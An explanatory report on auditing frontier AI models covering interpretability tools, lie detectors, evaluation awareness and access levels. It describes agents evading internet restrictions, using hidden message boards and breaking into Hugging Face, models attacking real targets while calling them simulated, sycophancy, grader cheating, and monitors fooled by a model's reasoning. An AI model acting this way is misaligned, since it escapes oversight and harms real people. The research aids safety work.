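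*AuditBench*'s honesty steering made the agent worse, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better version. With it, the agent succeeded in about 83% to 91% of runs on the models trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% for chat alone. Raw text continuation, the best prompting method, had scored 83% and 87% on those groups, so an internal method now performs about as well on the easier half of the models.

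Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on to the parameters, called an introspection adapter, that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 with known behaviours, trained one adapter to make all of them report those behaviours accurately, and then attached it to models it had not been trained on. With the adapter, the agent succeeded on 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than six percentage points. On the copy of Marks and colleagues' model, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 habits, while the unmodified model reported only 2. The model never stated the goal that connected the habits, so an auditor would still have to work it out.

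The adapter also works best on behaviour that someone added after the base model was finished. When the behaviour was already in the model the researchers built the adapter from, it appeared in 8% to 10% of answers instead of 22% to 26%. This is a drawback for a company that adapts someone else's model, because it would particularly want to know about faults the model already had.

### When seeing inside has something to add

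Prompting often does well in these games because the model reveals its behaviour when asked in the right way. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by deciding how truthful each model would be. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on some of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no useful explanation, and some confidently described a wrong rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

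Asking a truthful model for its reasons worked at least as well as any internal method. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods, which measure how much each fact would change the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mostly showed which facts the model represented, whether or not it used them.

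Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal method can add. Let *I* be the information that the method provides about the model's next answer, measured in natural units, beyond what the auditor already knows from its earlier answers and explanations. Then, for an auditor who makes the best possible use of everything,

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2}}$$

If *I* is 0.02, the gain cannot exceed 10 percentage points. If *I* is zero, the method cannot help predict that answer, even if it reveals a lot about other things. So the value of internal access depends on the question and on how much of the answer can already be learned from the outputs.

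### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied the combined effect of an auditor's access, data and compute, whereas companies and auditors tend to argue about access alone. Access was how far into the model the auditor could see, starting with the outputs and then adding the internal layers one at a time. Data was the number of answers the auditor could collect. Compute was the size of the detector, a small network that the auditor trained. The researchers trained a detector for each of many combinations of the three and recorded how well it did.

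They then drew level curves, which connect combinations that work equally well. Suppose a company refuses to reveal its model's activations, and the auditor asks to send ten times as many questions instead. If both arrangements lie on the same curve, the auditor loses nothing by the trade. If no number of extra questions is enough to get back to the curve, they can't fully make up for the missing activations.

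**Estimating a fairness gap.** The auditor had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\text{average output for group 1} - \text{average output for group 2}\,\right|$$

Across 1,650 small models built for the purpose, more access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more data reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was large enough to use it. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs, so activations are a poor substitute for more answers. If an auditor estimates the gap by comparing the two groups' average outputs, using *n* answers split evenly between them, the typical sampling error is 2*σ*/√*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the outputs within each group. With *σ* at 0.25, the error is about 0.05 for 100 answers and about 0.025 for 400.

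**Detecting altered answers.** Here a dishonest developer ran the model on a different input from the one the auditor had sent, and reported that result. Goyal and colleagues scored the detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen altered answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no outputs, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data and compute the auditor had, because either answer is plausible by itself.

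Seeing the raw score behind each yes or no added 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. That layer probably retains traces of the input the model actually processed. These gains raised the average to only about 0.69, so many alterations were still hard to spot even with full access. The developer in this experiment also passed on genuine activations from the other input. Goyal and colleagues think that forging several consistent layers would be harder than changing one answer, but they didn't test a developer that tried.

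**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were told either to be truthful or to deceive, then answered true-or-false questions. The detector had to identify the lies without seeing those instructions. The table gives the average AUROC, and the top left figure was calculated from the reported gain.

| Transcripts for training the detector | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
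|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. The extra transcripts made up for most, but not all, of the missing access. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

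The trade-off between access and data varied between models. Detectors given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. The Mistral model was also the only one for which extra data could fully replace access to the hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another. The maps of these trade-offs are also somewhat optimistic, because they show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen using the test data.

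Goyal and colleagues did not vary auditors' access to training data, but they suggest adding it to the framework. An experiment that varied this access could compare an auditor who has only the finished model with one who also has the developer's records. It would test the case for full-cycle control more directly than any of these games.

### Lie detectors and unfamiliar lies

The lie detectors earned their high scores on the same kind of lie they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested them, without further training, on three other kinds. In the first, a model denied knowing something after the user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, it claimed the opposite of how it usually describes itself.

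With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An AUROC of 0.67 means the detector rates a random honest answer as more suspicious than a random lie about one time in three. On the lies about choices, the detector was no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

Training on more of the same data often made detectors worse at spotting unfamiliar lies. Those that used hidden layers lost 0.015 to 0.028 on unfamiliar lies while they kept improving on familiar ones. More access also lowered the score for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors partly learned to recognise when a model had been instructed to deceive. Consistent with this, the detectors on Llama transferred best to lies about self-description, where the instructions can also tell the model to lie.

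Training a lie detector for an audit requires examples already labelled as lies, but the lies that most worry an auditor are the ones nobody has noticed. A developer may have more examples and deeper access than an outsider, but neither will help much if the examples are of the wrong kind. A bigger detector helped consistently, but only by about 0.03.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Some planted faults are probably too easy to find. To plant one, researchers usually fine-tune a finished model on a narrow set of texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 such models (1 to 32 billion parameters) with those of the original models. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even when the models were processing apparently unrelated text. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects and would leave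 much weaker traces.

Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the training method affects how well internal tools work. They used seven methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 models of about a billion parameters each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the tools still did far better on some of these models than on others. The tools usually did worse when the researchers worked the habit into the model's normal post-training, as might happen in a real company, than when they added it afterwards.

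They also trained 96 models on the outputs of models that had the habits. An activation oracle exposed the habit 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in those that had learned it from another model. This gives some support to Microsoft AI's worry about inherited traits, because habits acquired through distillation were harder to detect in the finished model.

The tools generally did best when they could compare the model with a version from before it acquired the habit. This favours a developer that has its own checkpoints. But even the developer's comparison would isolate the habit less cleanly than these experiments did, because post-training changes thousands of other things at the same time.

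Planting a fault can also damage the model in ways that make the fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some models with planted faults had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation, and that some of their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. Across 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens (correlation 0.76). That is too few models to prove that the damage hid the faults, but it means a tool might fail on a damaged model and work on a healthy one.

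Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to real users instead of planting it, then changed the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts because two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The team collected many such cases, then gave an AI agent the original conversation and asked it whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

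Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three tools had helped in auditing games, but none improved the agents' predictions on either of the main models tested. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them as cause and effect. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The task is somewhat artificial, since anyone with the model could make the edit and observe the result, and the agents were not allowed to steer the model. Still, the finding is a serious warning against assuming that success on planted faults will carry over to natural ones.

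The size and age of the models tested are further reasons for caution. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and has a fortieth as many parameters as Kimi K3, and many of the other models are far smaller. A stronger model might be better at hiding a fault or better at explaining itself, and these experiments can't show which. Treutlein and colleagues' test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the main exception, but its saboteurs weren't trained to hide.

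One recent method has worked on both kinds of fault. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model which already has a behaviour should need less training to show it openly. They fine-tuned models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a random fraction *p* of the adjustable parameters change, and calculated

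$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

A high *R* at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already there. The method distinguished seven of the *AuditBench* models from an ordinary model. It also worked on Qwen3.6, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that trigger this false claim, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With *p* at 5%, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

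An auditor using this method has to guess the behaviour but doesn't need to know which situation triggers it. A company could let outsiders run the method through a fine-tuning service without handing over the model's parameters. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

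## What developers have learned and missed in models they fully control

Auditors in those experiments looked for faults that other researchers had planted. OpenAI and Anthropic also face faults that nobody planted, and they have more to work with than any of those auditors did. They hold their models' parameters, training data, checkpoints and logs, and they employ the people who built the models. When one of their models surprises them, lack of access can't be the reason. Their published incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because a company has little reason to write about problems it foresaw and may not disclose every one it missed. But the better accounts have enough detail to compare what a developer had available with how soon it noticed the problem and how well it could explain it.

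### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on behaviour tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions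 that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a later, more specific account, it wrote that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

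For example, suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 2 points below a plain one, and each of three new rewards scores it 1 point above. The flattering answer still scores lower if developers add any one of the new rewards, but it scores 1 point higher if they add all three, so training makes the model flatter people. Testing each change separately would not reveal this, and ten changes have 1,024 combinations, far too many to train a full-size model for each.

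OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report testing that explanation by retraining the model with one change left out, which only OpenAI could have done. Controlling the parameters did let OpenAI restore the earlier version within days, but a company running a downloaded model could have done the same if it had kept the old copy.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carried out long tasks with software tools, and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got around the restrictions and set up a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face,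 according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production servers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent left the first message on a message board on 12 May, during a training run. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 4 July, heavy agent activity brought down an internal service. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and by 11 July they were running commands at Hugging Face.

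Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, although OpenAI had logs of everything the agents wrote.

OpenAI also had software that could have read those logs in time. The company already used it to monitor models' written reasoning in many large training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the investigators had improved their monitoring methods with hindsight.

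The logs were much more useful afterwards. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so the trouble came largely from agents stuck on problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as the run went on. OpenAI believes the messaging grew out of other training that had taught agents to work together.

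Many agents already had the answers. They kept attacking because they had read online about a stricter grader, which also checked how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra attacks could not have raised the agents' scores. An engineer who knew exactly how the grader worked would have had no reason to expect this behaviour.

OpenAI then found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. The models' behavior in ChatGPT was therefore a poor guide to what similar models would do in a research test without those protections.

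### Anthropic's revised diagnosis

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, all in hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository and got into a real security company's database.

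The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. These included a fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months without knowing it. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

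In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated, so the company concluded that Claude had attacked real targets by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

Anthropic changed its assessment after further experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task, and those copies were much more likely to judge that it came from a real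 system. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

Another model, which was unreleased, had looked more reassuring because it stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. But when researchers replayed that moment many times, it stopped in only about one replay in eighteen, so the original transcript alone would have made the model seem more restrained than it was.

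Anthropic also examined the models' activations and found only weak evidence that the models' statements differed from their internal states. The replays were more informative, and they require the transcript and a way to restart the model partway through it. A developer could offer both to an outsider without sharing any parameters.

The biased reasoning also made Anthropic's monitoring less effective. One of its monitors, itself a Claude model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, because the reasoning led it to believe that nothing was real. When researchers showed it only the actions, it flagged about half.

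Mythos 5 behaved similarly for another tester. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the British institute in which the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the test for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so the cause probably isn't peculiar to Anthropic's training.

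### Searching the training for a cause

Anthropic could search Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning, but it found no definitive root cause. Researchers found mild versions in roughly 2% to 3% of training episodes. For example, the model would decide that a forbidden shortcut was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it. The habit became less common during training, which suggests that training wasn't rewarding it. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated, mostly in flawed tasks whose intended solution was unavailable.

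Anthropic did find a decision it now regrets. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible, where the model earned a reward only for accepting the obstacle. Staff suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. The second version's training left them out and penalised unnecessary questions. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version.

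To test the effect of such tasks, researchers trained a new branch from a checkpoint in the middle of training, using a wider set of these tasks. An AI grader then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the middle of training | 5.2 |
| Released model | 4.1 |
| New branch with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |

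The normal training lowered the score by 1.1 points and the new branch by 2.4. This is good evidence that the extra tasks help, but weaker evidence that leaving them out caused the incident, because the new branch used more tasks than Anthropic had ready at the time and the scores come from simulations.

No outside user could have run this experiment. Someone with the finished parameters could train the model further to reduce biased reasoning, but couldn't return to the middle of its training and try the other choice. Being able to go back is perhaps the clearest benefit of full-cycle control in any of these cases. Yet when Anthropic made the original choice, it had both versions and the results of its own tests, and those tests didn't cover this behaviour.

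The company has also disclosed that its software didn't always follow the training procedure it had chosen. In about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error let the code that calculated rewards see the model's written reasoning. That can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a good score, which would make the reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring the model later.

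### Learning from records of real use

Developers have had more success when they could compare tests with what their models did in ordinary work. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model for long tasks after the model caused several incidents. Staff turned the failures into tests and worked on the model's alignment and monitoring. They found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Tests need to predict real behaviour in this way, but often don't. A customer would not have seen the original incidents or the later records that confirmed the improvement.

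OpenAI also uses such records to look for problems before a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations from a recent model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the responses instead. This makes the mix of subjects realistic and gives the new model fewer clues that it is being tested. Someone still has to decide what to look for in the responses. Replaying a million conversations through the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would have produced plenty of flattery, but OpenAI had no test that measured it.

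A company that serves someone else's model to the public can also collect such records, but it can't trace a problem back into the original training. Anthropic was able to do this when Claude replied to English speakers in Russian.

### Tests that the model recognises

When Anthropic recreated the hacking incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic and the British institute disagree about why the newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved them, or they may be better at noticing a test.

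This second possibility, called evaluation awareness, is now very common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic therefore looks inside the model for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

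A short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *p* when it doesn't suspect a test and *q* when it does. It suspects a test in a share *a* of actual tests and a share *b* of real use. Then

$$\text{rate in real use} - \text{rate in tests} = (a-b)(p-q)$$

If a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of tests and 10% of real use, and misbehaves 10% of the time when suspicious and 30% when not, the tests find misbehaviour in 12% of cases, while the true rate in use is 28%. If it misbehaves equally often whether or not it is suspicious, the tests are accurate however often it suspects them. A developer therefore can't tell how wrong its tests are just from knowing how often the model suspects them, even if that is 96% of the time. A rate that high also makes it hard to measure how often the model misbehaves when it isn't suspicious, since only about 40 of every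 1,000 tests would go unsuspected, and those 40 may be unusual in other ways.

Outsiders have found one case where the gap between *p* and *q* looks large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that tempted it to. Adding one line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour lowered this to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single artificial task, but tests on Fable 5.1 would not have prepared anyone for Fable 5.2's larger response.

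OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed them substantially in the other direction.

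This may help explain the hacking incidents. A model may behave well if it treats its situation as a test of good conduct, but attack whatever it can reach if it treats it as a test of hacking skill. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only when its reasoning treated the setting, or the people in it, as fake. That belief is correct in a simulation, so the developer can't easily tell whether it is a sensible inference or an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting the bad behaviour as important evidence whichever it is, which seems prudent because Mythos 5 used the same excuse on the real internet.

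Developers are better placed than most outsiders to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They can suppress this recognition by steering the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Neither method removes the problem, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets out adversarial audits and monitoring during training and use, as well as fixed tests.

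### When the model does the developing

People at these companies now do less of the development themselves. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

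Claude writes most of the code and is also taking over some of the decisions. In one internal experiment, researchers compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.

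Anthropic still controls development because it can change the training, stop a run or refuse to release a model. OpenAI used the same powers after the July incident, when it locked away the main model's parameters and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Anthropic's understanding of that development is more likely to suffer than its control. If Claude writes a training task and another copy of Claude reviews it, the company has a complete record of a choice that perhaps no employee has thought about. Models have learned to cheat from flawed training tasks, so a mistake in a task can shape the next model, which then helps to write the tasks for its successor. In an essay quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic gave a similar warning that occasional misaligned behaviour might build on itself, becoming more common and harder to explain until people could no longer control the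 models.

Developers have too many records to review without AI. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, simple software picked out 9.2 million transcripts and Claude reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work, and some of the incidents ran for more than a day. But the reviewing model may share the faults of the model it reviews, or accept that model's excuses, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5.

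OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the long term, it aims for a system that shuts down severe cases automatically.

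## Access, standards and law for outside audits

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how much to publish about these incidents. People who want to rely on such accounts need an independent auditor to check them, and the auditor can check only what the company or the law allows an outsider to see.

### What an audit is

An audit checks a stated claim against evidence, whereas a general test measures something about a model, such as how often it deceives users, without a prior claim about what the result should be. If the test finds deception in 2% of conversations, the result is informative, but the model has neither passed nor failed. If the company had stated beforehand that the rate under those conditions was below 1%, the result would contradict that claim.

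The claim also determines which evidence matters. If a company says it kept certain data out of training, an auditor needs the training records. The claim must be specific enough that evidence could refute it, unlike a promise to take safety seriously.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a particular statement is true, such as a company's figure for the computing it used in training. It uses "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it. The paper proposes audits of leading developers in which auditors with access to non-public information would verify the company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

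Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside assessments around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, wants to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers accepting them.

### Four claims about subversion

The clearest example comes from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It concerns subversion, which means a model trying to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. To continue safely, Apollo argues, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

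1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect any reasoning about subversion.

An auditor can check the claim about training only with records of the training itself. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes what those records could show. The most direct evidence against the claim would be training episodes in which the model reasoned about deceiving its developer and then received a high reward. To find them, an auditor needs the reinforcement learning tasks, the graders, and the transcripts of the model's attempts with their scores. The examples of good answers that the company trained the model on also matter, because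 faulty examples could teach the behaviour directly. Tests on saved checkpoints require less access, but they show only how the model acts on the auditor's tasks, not what training rewarded.

The auditor would also want a log of what staff noticed during training and what they changed in response. Suppose the model writes alarming reasoning, and the company responds by training it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible. If the company does it every time, it is in effect training the model to write reasoning that looks harmless, even though no grader ever scored the reasoning. The auditor could see this pattern in the log but not in any single dataset.

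Evidence for the claim about tests is easier to get, but it is also harder to trust. When Apollo Research tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples. The evaluators had three days and could see the model's written reasoning on only two. They concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

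To do better, an evaluator has to change what the model believes about its situation. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes how researchers did this with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning partway through a task, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Apollo also wants evaluators to have access to fine-tuning, the model's activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and any steering tool the developer uses to suppress awareness of tests.

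The claim that subversion never happened during internal use is very hard to confirm, though a single example would refute it. The evidence is in the logs of the company's own agents. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 transcripts chosen at random from 481 million, the number Anthropic covered in its wider search for incidents. If the auditor finds no subversion, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%, but there could still be up to about 144,000 cases. A company therefore needs software that searches every transcript, and the auditor has to check that software.

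*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators examine whether monitors cover all the agent activity that matters and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff follow up the alerts. Evaluators would need access to the monitoring system, the agents' logs and incident reports, and the people who handle them. Coverage deserves particular attention because OpenAI had suitable monitoring software before the July break-in but wasn't running it on the tests where the trouble began.

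An auditor can test the company's claim that it would detect subversive reasoning, even if none has happened yet, by planting examples and counting how many the monitor misses. If the auditor plants 100 examples and the monitor catches them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of similar cases. A model that hides its intentions may produce different cases, so the auditor also needs to know whether training has distorted the model's written reasoning and whether important thoughts appear there at all. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in 0.8%. Anthropic needed the model's activations to find the unspoken cases.

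The other claims partly depend on this one, because a company learns little from finding no subversion in its logs if the monitor can't detect subversive reasoning. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining these four areas.

### Why testing the finished model may be too late

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo argues for starting earlier. A model could hide a harmful goal only if it were good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning were too obscure for people to work out how it would act in other situations. If either condition fails, evaluators can find good evidence of the goal. A model might acquire the goal before it meets both conditions, so testing a checkpoint from the middle of training could reveal a goal that the finished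 model would hide.

Apollo Research thinks this is likely but is very uncertain. Nobody has yet seen a model develop a stable hidden goal of this kind outside an experiment, so there is no real example of how one would look during training. Such a goal might also be undetectable throughout training, in which case earlier tests would not help.

A stronger reason to start audits earlier is that companies use models internally before they release them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The agents' first message board appeared during training in May, which supports this argument. But outside access in May might not have been enough, because OpenAI's own staff saw the board that month and still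 didn't prevent the break-in.

Late testing also puts evaluators under time pressure, because every day they spend on a nearly finished model can delay its release. An assessment during training can run alongside development, so evaluators would have time to follow up an odd result while the developer could still change the training.

### How much an evaluator gets to see

Companies and evaluators often describe access simply as black-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed. An evaluator who can read every activation may still waste days if nobody explains which safeguards are switched on. This information could include descriptions of the training data, the company's own test results, and details of how it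 deploys and protects the model. Evaluators have had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo and the British AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The paper combines access to the model and information about it into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses low risk |
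| AL2 | Also some internals, such as certain activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | Full access, including activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A very large jump in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

A developer can give an evaluator AL3 access without handing over a copy of the parameters. It can keep them on its own computers and let the evaluator request activations or fine-tuning through a controlled interface.

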